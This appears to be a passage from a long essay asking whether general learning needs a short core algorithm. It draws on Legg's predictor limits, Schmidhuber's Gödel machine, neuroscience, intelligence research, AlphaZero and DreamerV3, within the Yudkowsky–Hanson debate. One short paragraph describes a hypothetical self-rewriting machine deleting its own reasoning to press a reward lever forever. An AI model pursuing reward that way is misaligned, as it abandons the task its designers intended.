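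The researchers also tested whether one learner's bias could suit unrelated subjects. They took tables of data, such as those used to predict flight delays or advert clicks, and turned each row into an image with one pixel per column. They then trained networks designed for photographs on these images. The networks learned well enough that the researchers could mathematically guarantee most of their accuracy on new rows, even though the images had no visual structure. In another experiment, the language model GPT-3 gave much higher probabilities to number sequences with simple rules than to those with complex ones. Untrained language models with random weights also gave higher probabilities to simple sequences.

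This is good evidence that a general learner can have a useful bias before it sees any data. But a preference for simplicity is much less than an ability to reason. The experiment with tables shows that a network built for photographs can learn about flights, but not that it learns about them as efficiently as a specialised system would.

Goldblum and colleagues also point out that a program can choose the learner for each problem automatically, by trying many and keeping whichever does best on data held back to compare them. They found that this loses little accuracy even with many candidates. It combines the learners into one algorithm, though Hanson could reasonably call that algorithm a set of tools with a program that selects among them. The algorithm is short only if the learners in it are short.

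### What a short predictor cannot learn

Solomonoff's predictor is simple and universal but impossible to run. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved that no predictor can be simple, universal and possible to run all at once.

For any predictor that runs on a real computer, the proof constructs a second program that runs the predictor, reads its prediction for the next symbol and prints the opposite. The predictor is then wrong about every symbol. The second program is only a few lines longer than the predictor, so the sequence it prints is about as simple as the predictor. A predictor able to learn every sequence with a complexity of up to, say, a million bits must therefore be about a million bits long, even with unlimited time and data. Predictors that give probabilities do no better, because the second program can print whichever symbol the predictor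 rates less likely. Solomonoff's predictor avoids this problem only because no program can compute its predictions.

The theorem requires powerful predictors to be complicated, but this applies only to their length before they see any data. It seems to support Hanson, but Issawiki's distinction between a program and what it learns applies here too. Legg gives the example of repeating strings. A few lines of code can detect that a string repeats and copy the last repetition, whether the repeating part has ten symbols or ten million. After seeing the longer one, the program has ten million symbols in memory that nobody wrote into it.

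A predictor has to be long only for sequences that depend on information it can't learn by observing them. Legg shows that these sequences are extremely hard to compute. One short predictor can learn every sequence whose *n*th symbol takes fewer than 2^*n* steps to compute, apart from some exceptions at the start. It runs all programs of up to *n* bits for a limited time and uses the first one that matches the data to predict the next symbol. By the hundredth symbol, a sequence this predictor can't learn could need more than 10^30 steps for each new symbol, and ordinary data don't come from processes like that.

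So the theorem rules out a short algorithm that can learn everything, but not one that can learn everything people care about. However, Legg's short predictor is useless in practice, because after 100 symbols it would need up to about 6 × 10^60 steps to predict the next one. He also counts a sequence as learned if the predictor eventually stops making mistakes, however late, whereas the simplicity claim requires learning from modest amounts of data.

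The limit is also stricter for predictors that have to be fast. Legg notes that his argument still works if complexity includes computing time, because printing the opposite of a prediction takes barely longer than making the prediction. Any fast predictor therefore fails on some sequence that a computer can produce almost as fast. It is unclear how much this matters outside mathematics. Weather and grammar don't depend on what a learner predicts, though a poker opponent might try to work out the learner's predictions and act against them.

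Legg also proved that, although powerful predictors exist, beyond a certain complexity nobody can prove of any particular one that it learns everything up to that level. He estimates this limit at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of mathematical axioms. He concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a design for a program that relies on proof as much as possible and can rewrite all its own code, including the part that decides when to rewrite. It starts with any ordinary method for solving problems and searches for proofs while that method runs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, what its designers know about the environment, and a utility function, which is a formula for how well it is doing.

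The machine searches for new code and a proof that switching to it now would bring more utility than carrying on, and it switches when it finds both. Carrying on would include looking for even better code, so the proof has to show that switching immediately is better than waiting. Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite is "globally optimal" if the axioms are consistent. The comparison also takes lost time into account. In one of his examples, a hungry machine with an empty fridge has half an hour before the shops close, so it should set off now and plan the details of its route later.

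This is close to Yudkowsky's picture of an AI that improves its own thinking, but it doesn't lead to an all-purpose increase in intelligence. Each rewrite is better only according to the machine's utility function and its axioms about the environment. Schmidhuber mentions environments in which the machine would get the most reward by "becoming dumb". If it did best by pressing the same lever forever as fast as possible, it might delete its search for proofs, along with its ability to improve at anything else.

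A Gödel machine could make some improvements before it had worked on any task. For example, it might prove that doubling the speed of part of its proof search was worth the brief effort, whatever tasks came later. Most other changes would be harder to justify. To prove that a new way of learning was better, the machine would need axioms about which tasks were likely to come up. Its designers would have to supply those axioms, or the machine would have to get them from experience.

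It also has to ignore any change that it cannot prove is an improvement, either because no proof exists or because finding one would take too long. Schmidhuber replies that humans have the same problem. But engineers often adopt changes because they worked in tests, without proving anything. He leaves open which theorems designers should add to the axioms to make a practical machine, which amounts to asking how much knowledge to build in.

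### How much do tasks have in common?

We can use Solomonoff's error bound to estimate how much an early stage of learning would help an ideal learner. Suppose that each task takes 10,000 bits to describe, and that some of those bits describe structure shared by all the tasks, such as cause and effect or the idea of a list. A learner that already knows the shared part only has to learn the rest. The number of remaining bits is the task's *conditional complexity*, the length of the shortest program that describes the task given what the learner already knows. The numbers below are invented.

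| Shared bits | Bits left to learn per task | Bound on total error per task | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 6,931 | none |
| 500 | 9,500 | 6,585 | 5% |
| 9,000 | 1,000 | 693 | 90% |

*Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* supports this calculation with a proof. After a learner has seen some data, its future errors are at most roughly the conditional complexity of the source given those data, plus a usually small extra term.

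If tasks share only 500 bits, learning the shared part first hardly helps, and the learner would do better to start directly on medicine or law. If they share 9,000, a learner that already has the shared part can learn each new task with a tenth of the error. Mathematics alone can't determine which figure is closer to the truth, because that depends on what tasks exist in the real world. Nobody can calculate the figure either, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, so researchers have to train learners on some tasks and measure how much faster they learn others.

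Even the 90% reduction would guarantee only a fixed proportional advantage, however small the target error. If the errors add up to at most *B*, then at most *B*/*e* steps can have an expected error above *e*. Cutting *B* to a tenth therefore cuts this limit to a tenth for every value of *e*.

A large shared part also isn't enough to show that the learner should study it first. If 100 tasks each require 10,000 bits, and 9,000 of those are the same for every task, a learner that started afresh each time would have to learn 1,000,000 bits in total. One that remembered the shared part would have to learn 109,000, made up of the 9,000 shared bits and 1,000 more for each task. But the total is the same if it learns the shared part during the first task, as Solomonoff's predictor would. A separate early stage only helps if its data are easier to get than data for real tasks. They might well be,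 because a computer can generate exercises easily, while medical records are scarce.

However, an ideal learner can't get more information out of data than went into them. If a 200-bit program generates the exercises, studying them can shorten the description of a later task by only about 200 bits, however many exercises there are. On this reasoning, exercises from a very short program could never teach the 9,000 shared bits.

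Unlike an ideal learner, a real one has limited time to think. The rules of Go fit on a page, and an ideal learner could work out perfect play from them without practising. AlphaGo Zero had to play millions of games against itself, and it learned a great deal from them even though they contained almost no information about Go beyond the rules. Exercises generated by a short program might likewise give a real network useful habits of computation that an ideal learner would not need. Solomonoff's theory can't predict how much such habits would help on other tasks, but researchers can study this with real networks, including ones they train to imitate universal prediction.

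## What do brains and human learning show?

The human brain is the best available example of a general learner that runs on limited hardware. People learn languages, trades and kinds of mathematics that didn't exist when the brain evolved, from far less data than a language model needs. If one short learning procedure makes this possible, the simplicity claim is true of at least one real mind. Human learning also offers a way to test the order claim, because teachers and psychologists have spent more than a century trying to improve thinking in general.

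### A uniform cortex

People depend on the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, for perception, language and planning. In 1978, the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that the whole neocortex works in basically the same way. Information Philosopher's *Vernon Mountcastle* quotes him as writing that there is "nothing intrinsically motor about the motor cortex, nor sensory about the sensory cortex". On this view, an area handles vision because it receives signals from the eyes, and understanding one small circuit would teach us a great deal about the rest.

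The cortex does look fairly uniform under a microscope. In *Brain Mechanisms of Vision*, Hubel and Wiesel (1979) described about 100,000 neurons beneath each square millimetre of surface, in half a dozen layers that each look much the same from place to place. But similar-looking tissue can still perform different computations, and Mountcastle later qualified his proposal. In *The columnar organization of the neocortex* (1997), he wrote that the small circuits within one large region share a basic design, but circuits in different regions may differ in their cells, connections and way of processing. Marcus, Marblestone and Dean (2014) went further in *The Atoms of Neural Computation*, suggesting that the cortex has a stock of different elementary operations, which each area combines in its own way. This would put the brain somewhere between a single algorithm and Hanson's thousands of modules.

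### Rewired ferrets and blind readers

A better test is to send a brain area signals from a different sense and see what it does with them. Mriganka Sur and his colleagues did this with newborn ferrets, whose brains are still very immature. *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* describes the surgery. The team damaged a part of the midbrain where many nerve fibres from the eyes normally end. They also cut the fibres that carry sound signals to the auditory thalamus, a relay station on the way to the auditory cortex. Fibres from the eyes then grew into the auditory thalamus, so the auditory cortex received visual signals while it developed.

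When the ferrets grew up, neurons in their auditory cortex responded to edges at particular angles, as neurons in the visual cortex do. Neurons that responded to similar angles were grouped in patches, and the connections between them resembled those of the visual cortex, although nobody had operated on the cortex itself. In a second experiment, the researchers rewired one side of the brain and trained the ferrets to respond differently to lights and sounds. The ferrets recognised lights as lights even when they relied mainly on the rewired pathway. After the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the ferrets could still detect sounds on that side but mostly failed to detect lights.

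*The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, an essay defending the idea of a single learning algorithm, concludes that auditory cortex can become visual cortex just by receiving visual data. Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, disagree, pointing out that the ferrets in the rewiring experiment only had to detect a light, which doesn't require neurons tuned to angles. They think the auditory and visual areas already perform similar operations on whatever signals they receive, so neither has to take on a new function. No one knows whether the experiment would have worked in the prefrontal cortex, which has a different layout.

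This objection weakens Mountcastle's idea less than it seems to. If two areas with different jobs perform similar operations, that is evidence of a shared design, at least among the areas that first receive signals from the senses. The ferret experiments provide much less evidence about the parts of the cortex that people use for reasoning.

Evidence from blind people is less clear. The visual cortex of people who have been blind from an early age becomes active when they read Braille or listen to complex sounds. In one experiment, when researchers disrupted this area with magnetic pulses, blind readers made twice as many Braille errors as when the pulses went into the air. Makin and Krakauer question this result because the pulses did more harm there than over the area that handles touch in the reading hand. The pulses' effects also spread through the brain. Later studies found most of the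 activity in higher visual areas, some of which may respond to touch in sighted people too. Merabet and colleagues (2008) blindfolded sighted adults for five days, and their visual cortex began to respond to touch. The response disappeared within a day after the blindfolds came off. Five days is probably too short to grow a new pathway, so the connections must already have been there.

Many babies who have strokes are left with lifelong disabilities, which suggests that a piece of cortex can't learn just any job. Language often survives damage to the left side of the brain, but it then depends on the matching areas on the right, which already help with language in most people. Makin and Krakauer conclude that cortical areas are never interchangeable, even in infancy. However, an area could run the same algorithm as its neighbours and still be unable to replace them because it lacks the right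 connections.

### The size of the genome

Another argument for a simple core is that the human genome limits how much a baby's brain can contain before it learns anything. The genome has about 3.1 billion letters. Each letter is one of four, so it carries two bits, and the whole genome holds about 775 megabytes. This is an upper limit on the figure in bytes requested on Issawiki.

The adult brain contains far more detail than that. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* gives round figures of 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. Specifying which neuron a connection leads to would take about 37 bits, so specifying all of them would take 3.7 × 10^15 bits, around 600,000 times the capacity of the genome. The genome is too small to list the connections, so it has to contain rules for growing a brain, and the remaining detail comes from learning and chance. The same essay points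 out that a large brain area doesn't need longer instructions than a small one, because the rules can repeat a pattern.

The real limit is probably much lower than 775 megabytes. In *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*, Rands and colleagues (2014) estimated how much of the genome natural selection preserves. Their estimate amounts to about 64 megabytes, which includes the instructions for the rest of the body as well as the brain.

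Evolution also had limited time. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated roughly six or seven million years ago, or perhaps 250,000 generations. Researchers who compared the two genomes in 2005 found about 35 million single-letter differences, most of which probably do nothing. It is hard to see how evolution could have added a module for each of the many things that people do and chimpanzees don't, and Byrnes relies on this to argue for a simple core.

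However, the limit is loose. A program that trains a small language model might take 30 kilobytes, not counting the software libraries it uses. Sixty-four megabytes is about 2,000 times as much, or roughly the text of a hundred novels. Even a small fraction of that could hold a lot of the built-in content that Hanson expects.

Growth rules can also produce very specific abilities. In *A Critique of Pure Learning*, Zador (2019) used the genome's small size to argue almost the opposite of what Byrnes does. He thinks most animal behaviour depends on innate wiring, which the genome has to describe in compressed form. Horses can walk within hours of birth and spiders can hunt without being taught, so a compact genome can produce innate skills. The genome's size limits the length of the starting program, but it doesn't show that the program is a pure learning rule.

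The comparison with chimpanzees limits only what evolution could have added in the human lineage. Chimpanzee brains were already the product of hundreds of millions of years of evolution. A modest change, such as more neurons or a longer childhood, might have made a great difference to a chimpanzee-like brain while doing nothing for a brain that lacked what evolution had already built.

A short program may also be hard to find. There are about 10^2,408 possible programs of 1,000 bytes, and evolution tested its candidates over the lifetimes of enormous numbers of animals. Unlike evolution, researchers can reason about why a design works and study the finished brain, but nobody knows whether these advantages are enough.

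### What babies start with

The developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke has collected much of the evidence that babies are born with some knowledge of the world. In *Core Knowledge*, Spelke and Kinzler (2007) argued that infants have separate innate systems for representing objects, agents, numbers and space, and perhaps a fifth for social partners. Each system is narrow. Infants expect an object to move as a connected whole and not to pass through other objects, but they can track only about three objects at once.

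Izard and colleagues (2009), in *Newborn Infants Perceive Abstract Numbers*, tested babies about two days old. The babies heard sequences in which a syllable repeated a fixed number of times, such as four or twelve, and then saw pictures of four or twelve objects. They looked longer at the pictures that matched the number of sounds. Babies this young have had little time to learn that sights and sounds can both be counted, although they have had some experience.

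Researchers can control an animal's experience much better than a human's. For *Intuitive Physical Reasoning about Occluded Objects by Inexperienced Chicks*, Chiandetti and Vallortigara (2011) raised chicks that had never seen one object hide another. When the object a chick had bonded with disappeared, the chick could look for it behind either of two screens. The chicks went to the screen large enough to hide it, although they had no chance to learn this rule from examples.

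The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks AI systems need similar starting points. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he pointed out that the game-playing program AlphaZero learned without human games, but its designers had built in a method of searching through possible moves. He listed ten kinds of machinery that a general AI might need from the start, including representations of objects, operations over variables, a sense of cause and effect, and the ability to distinguish an individual thing from its category.

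Marcus argues that learning needs something innate to work with, though he doesn't deny that people learn most of what they know. Some items on his list, such as operations over variables, could belong to any general learner, while others describe the physical world. Ten items would still make a fairly short starting program, so he could be right about innateness without Hanson being right about thousands of modules. His list is a bigger problem for the idea that an AI could learn to reason with no assumptions about the world.

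Specialised brain areas are mixed evidence for innate modules. Most people have an area on the underside of the brain that responds more to faces than to anything else. In *Seeing Faces Is Necessary for Face-Domain Formation*, Arcaro and colleagues (2017) raised monkeys without letting them see faces, and the monkeys did not develop the usual face areas. But when Ratan Murty and colleagues (2020) had blind people who had never seen a face feel 3D-printed faces with their hands, the usual face area responded. The two results may be compatible if early connections determine where the area can develop, but it still needs experience with faces, by sight or touch, to develop.

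Reading shows that a specialised area in an adult brain isn't proof of a specialised program at birth. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, so evolution can't have produced a brain area for reading, but skilled readers have one in nearly the same place from person to person. Saygin and colleagues (2016) scanned children at age five, before they could read, and again at eight. Each child's brain connections at five predicted where the reading area would later appear.

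A brain also needs drives that motivate its learning. Hunger, pain and curiosity depend heavily on older structures below the cortex, and evolution had to specify at least some of what these structures respond to. Newborns turn towards face-like patterns within hours of birth, which gives them plenty of experience of faces. Even *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* counts the reward machinery and a small library of simple circuits as innate, and describes the reward machinery as somewhat complicated. Babies may learn efficiently partly because these drives determine what they learn from.

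### The human general factor

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even seemingly unrelated ones such as vocabulary and mentally rotating shapes. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman explained this with a general factor, *g*, a single statistical dimension that explains much of the shared variation in people's scores. According to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, *g* typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in intelligence tests and predicts school results, income and lifespan.

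Yudkowsky saw these correlations as evidence for a simple core. Hanson pointed out that a general factor would appear even if a mind's modules varied independently, as long as most tasks used many of them. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson had made this point against Spearman in 1916, when he constructed ten imaginary tests, each depending on between 20 and 1,500 separate causes. No cause affected all ten tests, but their correlations formed the orderly pattern that Spearman took as the sign of a general factor.

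For example, suppose everyone has 1,000 mental modules, and the quality of one is unrelated to the quality of any other. Each test uses a random half of them, and a person's score is the total quality of those modules.

1. If the quality of each module has a variance of 1, scores on a test that uses 500 modules have a variance of 500.
2. Each module in the first test has a one-in-two chance of also being in the second, so the tests share about 250.
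3. Only the shared modules make the two scores rise and fall together, so their covariance is 250.
4. The correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the two variances, which is 250/√(500 × 500) = 0.5.

More generally, Tredoux (2025) explains in *A Gaggle of g's* that if two tests use fractions *p* and *q* of the modules, their scores correlate at √(*pq*). Tests that use 90% and 40% would correlate at 0.6, while two that each use 10% would correlate at 0.1. The number of modules cancels out, so a mind with 100,000 of them would give the same results. If ten tests all correlate at 0.5, one dimension accounts for 55% of the variance in their scores, which is within the range for real intelligence tests.

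The statistician Cosma Shalizi ran a more varied simulation in *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007). He gave 1,000 imaginary people 2,766 independent abilities and tested them with 11 tests that each used at least 232 of those abilities. Only three abilities contributed to every test, but a single factor still described 48% of the variance. When he repeated the simulation 1,000 times, the average was 29%. His scores also passed a standard check for whether one factor is enough to explain the correlations. Real intelligence tests fail this check, so his simulated scores fit a single factor better than real ones do. Shalizi says the correlations don't show that *g* is real, but that none of this proves it isn't.

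Tredoux thinks Thomson's model is essentially the same as Spearman's. A module that can contribute to any test is already a small piece of general ability, and the fraction of modules a test uses plays the same role as the strength of its connection to *g*. This is a fair point about the statistics, but the difference still matters to an engineer, who would have one thing to improve in Spearman's model and 1,000 in Thomson's. Tredoux's other objection seems more serious. Solving a hard problem usually requires several steps in the right order, and adding up modules doesn't explain how the mind coordinates them.

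*Measuring mental capacity* concludes that the two models are statistically indistinguishable, so test scores can't show which is right. Kovacs (2016) says that nobody has identified a cause of *g*, if there is one. Psychologists haven't found the independent modules either, and nearly all the abilities they can measure are correlated, which is some evidence against Thomson's model.

A more basic problem with using *g* as evidence about the design of the mind is that *g* describes differences between people, not how any one person thinks. Everyone has a heart, so having one explains none of the variation in how fast people run. Similarly, if every human brain used the same learning algorithm, the algorithm wouldn't explain why some people score higher than others. Those differences could come from health, the speed of neurons or education. So the simplicity claim could be true with or without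 a general factor.

### Can people train their minds in general?

People have made the order claim about human learning too. Many nineteenth-century teachers believed that studying Latin and geometry strengthened the mind much as exercise strengthens a muscle. They expected pupils to be better at law, business or anything else they took up, even though they might forget the grammar and the proofs.

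The psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth tested whether practising one task improves performance on others in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function upon the Efficiency of Other Functions* (1901). In one experiment, a few people practised estimating the areas of paper shapes until they became much more accurate. Their estimates for larger pieces and different shapes also improved, but only by about a third to a half as much. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice helps with another task only to the extent that the two tasks share specific elements.

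In 1924, Thorndike published a study of more than 8,000 American high-school pupils who had taken reasoning tests a year apart. The subjects they studied made little difference to how much they improved, and Latin and geometry had no special advantage. Latin may not even be the best preparation for other languages. *In Search of the Benefits of Learning Latin* (Haag and Stern, 2003) compared German students who were starting Spanish. Those who had studied French made fewer grammatical mistakes than those who had studied Latin, probably because French is more like Spanish.

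Working-memory training is the modern equivalent of Latin. People use working memory to hold information in mind while they work with it, and those with more of it tend to do better on reasoning tests. In a typical exercise, trainees watch a square jump around a screen while listening to a series of letters, and have to notice when the square's position or the letter matches the one from, say, three steps earlier. *Improving Fluid Intelligence with Training on Working Memory* (Jaeggi and colleagues, 2008) reported that a few weeks of this improved people's scores on reasoning puzzles they hadn't practised. Au and colleagues (2015) combined 20 studies of such training and found an average gain of 0.24 standard deviations, or about 3.6 IQ points.

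If the comparison group does nothing, the trained group may improve just because they expect to or feel they should try harder. An *active control group* makes the comparison fairer by spending a similar amount of time on another activity. In *Working Memory Training Does Not Improve Performance on Measures of Intelligence or Other Measures of "Far Transfer"* (2016), Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme examined 145 comparisons and found that training reliably improved performance on other working-memory tasks. But the gain in non-verbal reasoning was only about 0.05 standard deviations against active controls, or less than one IQ point, and they found no convincing improvement in reading or arithmetic. If better working memory improved other abilities, studies with larger working-memory gains should also have shown larger gains in those abilities, but they didn't.

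Sala and Gobet (2017) found a similar pattern in typically developing children. The average gain was 0.46 standard deviations on tasks similar to the training but only 0.12 on dissimilar ones (far transfer), and better-designed studies tended to find less far transfer. In *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, Sala and colleagues (2019) combined earlier meta-analyses of training in working memory, video games, music, chess and other activities. After they allowed for participants' expectations and journals' tendency to publish positive results, the average far transfer was zero.

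Two large experiments are consistent with these reviews. Owen and colleagues (2010), in *Putting Brain Training to the Test*, gave 11,430 people six weeks of online exercises. The participants improved on the exercises but not on other tests, even closely related ones. In a trial in 100 English primary schools, Jerrim and colleagues (2016) found that pupils who had received a year of chess lessons were no better at mathematics a year later than pupils in schools without the lessons.

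Schooling is the main exception. *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 42 datasets with more than 600,000 participants. Clever children tend to stay in school longer, so simply comparing IQ scores would exaggerate the benefit of schooling. The paper therefore used three kinds of study designed to avoid this problem.

| What the studies compare | IQ points gained per extra year of school |
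|---|---|
| People with different amounts of schooling, after allowing for an earlier IQ test | 1.2 |
| People before and after a law made everyone stay in school longer | 2.1 |
| Children of almost the same age who fall on either side of the cut-off for starting school | 5.2 |

Even the lowest figure is larger than the gain in reasoning from working-memory training when compared with active controls. The highest figure probably doesn't accumulate year after year, because it comes from young children tested soon after the extra schooling. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found benefits in every broad category of ability they examined, and some persisted into old age.

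A higher IQ score doesn't necessarily mean a higher general factor (*g*), however, because schools teach many of the skills that IQ tests measure. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015) studied 1,091 Scottish people who took an intelligence test at 11 and several more at about 70. The data best fitted a model in which education improved particular skills directly, rather than raising *g*, which would have improved all of them.

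Carlsson and colleagues (2015) reached a similar conclusion in *The Effect of Schooling on Cognitive Skills*. Young Swedish men took tests for military service on nearly random dates, so some had spent more days in school by then than others of the same age. Ten extra school days raised their scores on vocabulary and technical knowledge by about 0.01 standard deviations but didn't improve those on reasoning and spatial tests. Finn and colleagues (2014) studied 1,367 pupils in Boston and found that schools that greatly improved state exam results had almost no effect on working memory, processing speed or abstract reasoning. On balance, schooling seems to improve many specific skills more than it improves general reasoning, though the gains in Ritchie and Tucker-Drob's data were broad enough that it may improve both.

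Even if schooling raises *g*, that would only partly support the order claim, because schools teach a lot of content as well as any general habits of thought. Pupils may also spend close to 1,000 hours a year in class, while a course of working-memory training often lasts 10 to 20 hours. A much longer course of purely abstract exercises might do more, but nobody seems to have tested one that lasted for years.

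All these people had also been learning about the world since birth. By age ten, a child may already have learned most of the general habits that abstract exercises could teach. An untrained neural network hasn't, so the same kind of exercise might help it much more.

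## Does an algorithm that can learn many tasks get better at learning?

Researchers have built several algorithms that start *from scratch*, with random weights and no human examples, and master many different tasks. Such an algorithm is general, but the system running it doesn't necessarily get better at learning. Suppose a school uses one excellent teaching method for every subject, but each pupil takes only one course, such as French, carpentry or piano. The method works for every subject, yet none of the pupils has shown that they would learn a second one any faster. A method like this is all the simplicity claim requires, but for the order claim to hold, a pupil's early training must make every later course quicker.

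### How AlphaZero learns

DeepMind's AlphaZero is the best-known general algorithm of this kind. Silver, Hubert and colleagues gave it the rules of chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), but no human games or advice about strategy. It learned by playing against itself (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017).

1. A neural network takes in the position on the board. It produces a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. At first these are useless, because the weights are random.
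2. Before each move, the program searches ahead from the current position. It favours moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions so far, or that it has rarely tried. The share of the search that went to each move gives a new set of probabilities, which is usually better than the network's own.
3. The program plays both sides until the game ends, and the rules determine who won.
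4. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to bring the network's probabilities closer to those from the search, and its estimates closer to the real result. The improved network then guides the search in later games.

The error that training reduces is

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π*(*a*) · ln *p*(*a*) + *c*‖*θ*‖²

Here *z* is the real result and *v* is the network's estimate of it. For each move *a*, *π*(*a*) is the probability from the search and *p*(*a*) is the probability from the network. The last term discourages very large weights. If the network estimated 0.2 and the player lost, the first term is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44. If the search gave a move a probability of 0.6 and the network gave it 0.1, that move adds 1.38 to the error. It would add 0.31 if the network had also given it 0.6.

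AlphaZero soon overtook the strongest programs of the time. The last column shows its results in 100-game matches after training.

| Game | Training time before overtaking an earlier program | Final match |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 4 hours (Stockfish) | 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses against Stockfish |
| Shogi | Under 2 hours (Elmo) | 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses against Elmo |
| Go | 8 hours (AlphaGo Lee) | 60 wins and 40 losses against AlphaGo Zero |

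The researchers used the same network design and settings for all three games, except that they scaled the amount of random exploration to the typical number of legal moves. This is impressive because the design came from Go. Go suits the kind of network AlphaZero uses because a stone mainly affects its neighbours and the rules stay the same when the board is rotated. Chess suits it less well, because pawns only move forward and queens can cross the whole board in one move. *Learning to Play* (2026) calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a game-playing method could be both general and strong.

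But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. The shogi network started from random weights, although shogi, like chess, has pawns and a king to protect. So the experiment couldn't show whether mastering chess would have made shogi easier to learn.

AlphaZero also needed a huge amount of practice. Each network went through 700,000 updates on batches of 4,096 positions, or about 2.9 billion positions, and 5,000 specialised chips generated the games. That is far more than the modest amount of data that the stronger version of the simplicity claim requires. All three games also have two players, no hidden information and exact rules, so the program could search ahead knowing what each move would do. Marcus's objection that the designers built in this search matters here because the search would be much less useful for running a restaurant.

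### One more tool, or a sign of something bigger?

The earlier program AlphaGo Zero, which played only Go, had already restarted the argument between Yudkowsky and Hanson in October 2017. Yudkowsky made his case in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had used one network to suggest moves and another to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero did both with a single network, used none of what people had learned about Go over centuries, and reached a superhuman level in three days. DeepMind also trained a network on human games, and it played worse than the self-taught one. Han and colleagues later ran a related comparison on a 9×9 board.

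Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo Zero's results were the opposite of what Hanson's view predicted. If accumulated knowledge and many specialised parts were what mattered, discarding the knowledge and simplifying the program should have made it worse, and a single laboratory shouldn't have been able to get so far ahead. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than any human, without any AI improving itself. Yudkowsky admitted he had not predicted this and had lost money betting against such rapid progress. He also accepted that AlphaGo Zero clearly wasn't a general AI.

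Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple, general tools that outperform people. A short program can sort a million names faster than any clerk, and linear regression predicts better than most experts in some fields. None of these tools led to general intelligence, and engineers still solve most problems with complicated combinations of them. AlphaGo Zero was another good tool, but it was little evidence of whether a few such tools would ever be enough for general intelligence. He thought the best evidence would come from systems that are both strong and broad, and the main example was the human brain.

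One reader of the exchange pointed out that it matters whether "the AI" means the trained network, which plays one game, or the training setup, which can learn others. The setup is evidence for Yudkowsky's view that a simple design can produce a lot of skill, and AlphaZero strengthened that evidence two months later by learning two more games. The trained network is the kind of narrow tool Hanson described. Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson had an example of a system that used what it had learned about one subject to learn another.

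Yudkowsky anticipated the reply that Go is a special case because a program can generate all its own experience. He thought Hanson might next argue that many facts about the real world take a long time to learn, however fast an AI thinks. That objection is still reasonable, because an AI can play a million games of Go overnight but can't get experience of running restaurants that quickly.

### DreamerV3 learns its own model of the world

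AlphaZero was given the exact rules of each game, which is rarely possible outside board games. DreamerV3 instead learns to predict what will happen. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (*Nature*, 2025), Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues tested it with the same settings on more than 150 tasks in eight domains, including Atari games, simulated robots, three-dimensional mazes and the video game Minecraft.

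DreamerV3 trains three networks while the agent acts. The *world model* compresses what the agent sees into a short code and predicts the next code and reward for any action. The *critic* estimates how much reward will follow from a situation, and the *actor* chooses actions. The actor and critic train on short sequences that the world model generates, so the agent can learn from thousands of simulated attempts.

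Fixed settings are difficult because rewards can be a thousand times larger in one game than in another. A setting that works for small rewards may make learning unstable when they are large. DreamerV3 deals with this partly by compressing numbers with the function

symlog(*x*) = sign(*x*) · ln(|*x*| + 1)

This turns 10 into about 2.4 and 10,000 into about 9.2, so a thousandfold difference becomes roughly a fourfold one. The agent also rescales the total rewards it expects, to keep most of them between 0 and 1. In an earlier version of the paper, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), the researchers removed such techniques one at a time. Each helped on average but was critical for only some tasks. The agent's algorithm resembles the one Byrnes's critic imagined, with a moderate number of separate innovations that are all useful for learning in general.

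The earlier paper reports that on the mazes and other three-dimensional tasks, DreamerV3 used 100 million frames to exceed the scores that older agents had reached after a billion steps. In Minecraft, it became the first algorithm to collect diamonds from scratch, which requires finding or making 12 kinds of item in the right order. DreamerV3 used one graphics chip for nine days, whereas an earlier system had used 720 for nine days, along with recordings of human players. However, the researchers made blocks easier to break, because an agent that acts partly at random would struggle to hold a key down for long enough.

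All the agents found diamonds within 100 million steps, or up to 58 days of play at the game's normal speed. Expert players need 20 to 30 minutes, according to Scientific American (2025), though novices take longer. The comparison is somewhat unfair to DreamerV3, because even a novice already knows what a tree is and that digging makes a hole. But the order claim is about this kind of advantage, since a system that had become better at learning would bring something useful to a new game.

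DreamerV3 starts each task with new weights, so the Minecraft agent gains nothing from the agents that learned to walk or play Atari. Hafner and colleagues mention a single world model for many domains as future research. They found that DreamerV3 depends mostly on learning to reconstruct what it sees, rather than on rewards. An agent could perhaps do much of its learning before anyone gave it a task, though what it learned would still be about a particular world.

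The next version, Dreamer 4, relied more on recorded data. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap describe it as the first agent to get diamonds in Minecraft without playing the real game during training. It gets most of its knowledge from varied video and practises inside its world model. Training this way could be safer for robots, but it means the agent doesn't start with nothing.

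### Tiny networks that revise their answers

Another approach is to run a very small network many times on the same problem. Much of this work uses puzzles from ARC Prize's tests. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow an unstated rule, such as "fill in every closed shape", and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid.

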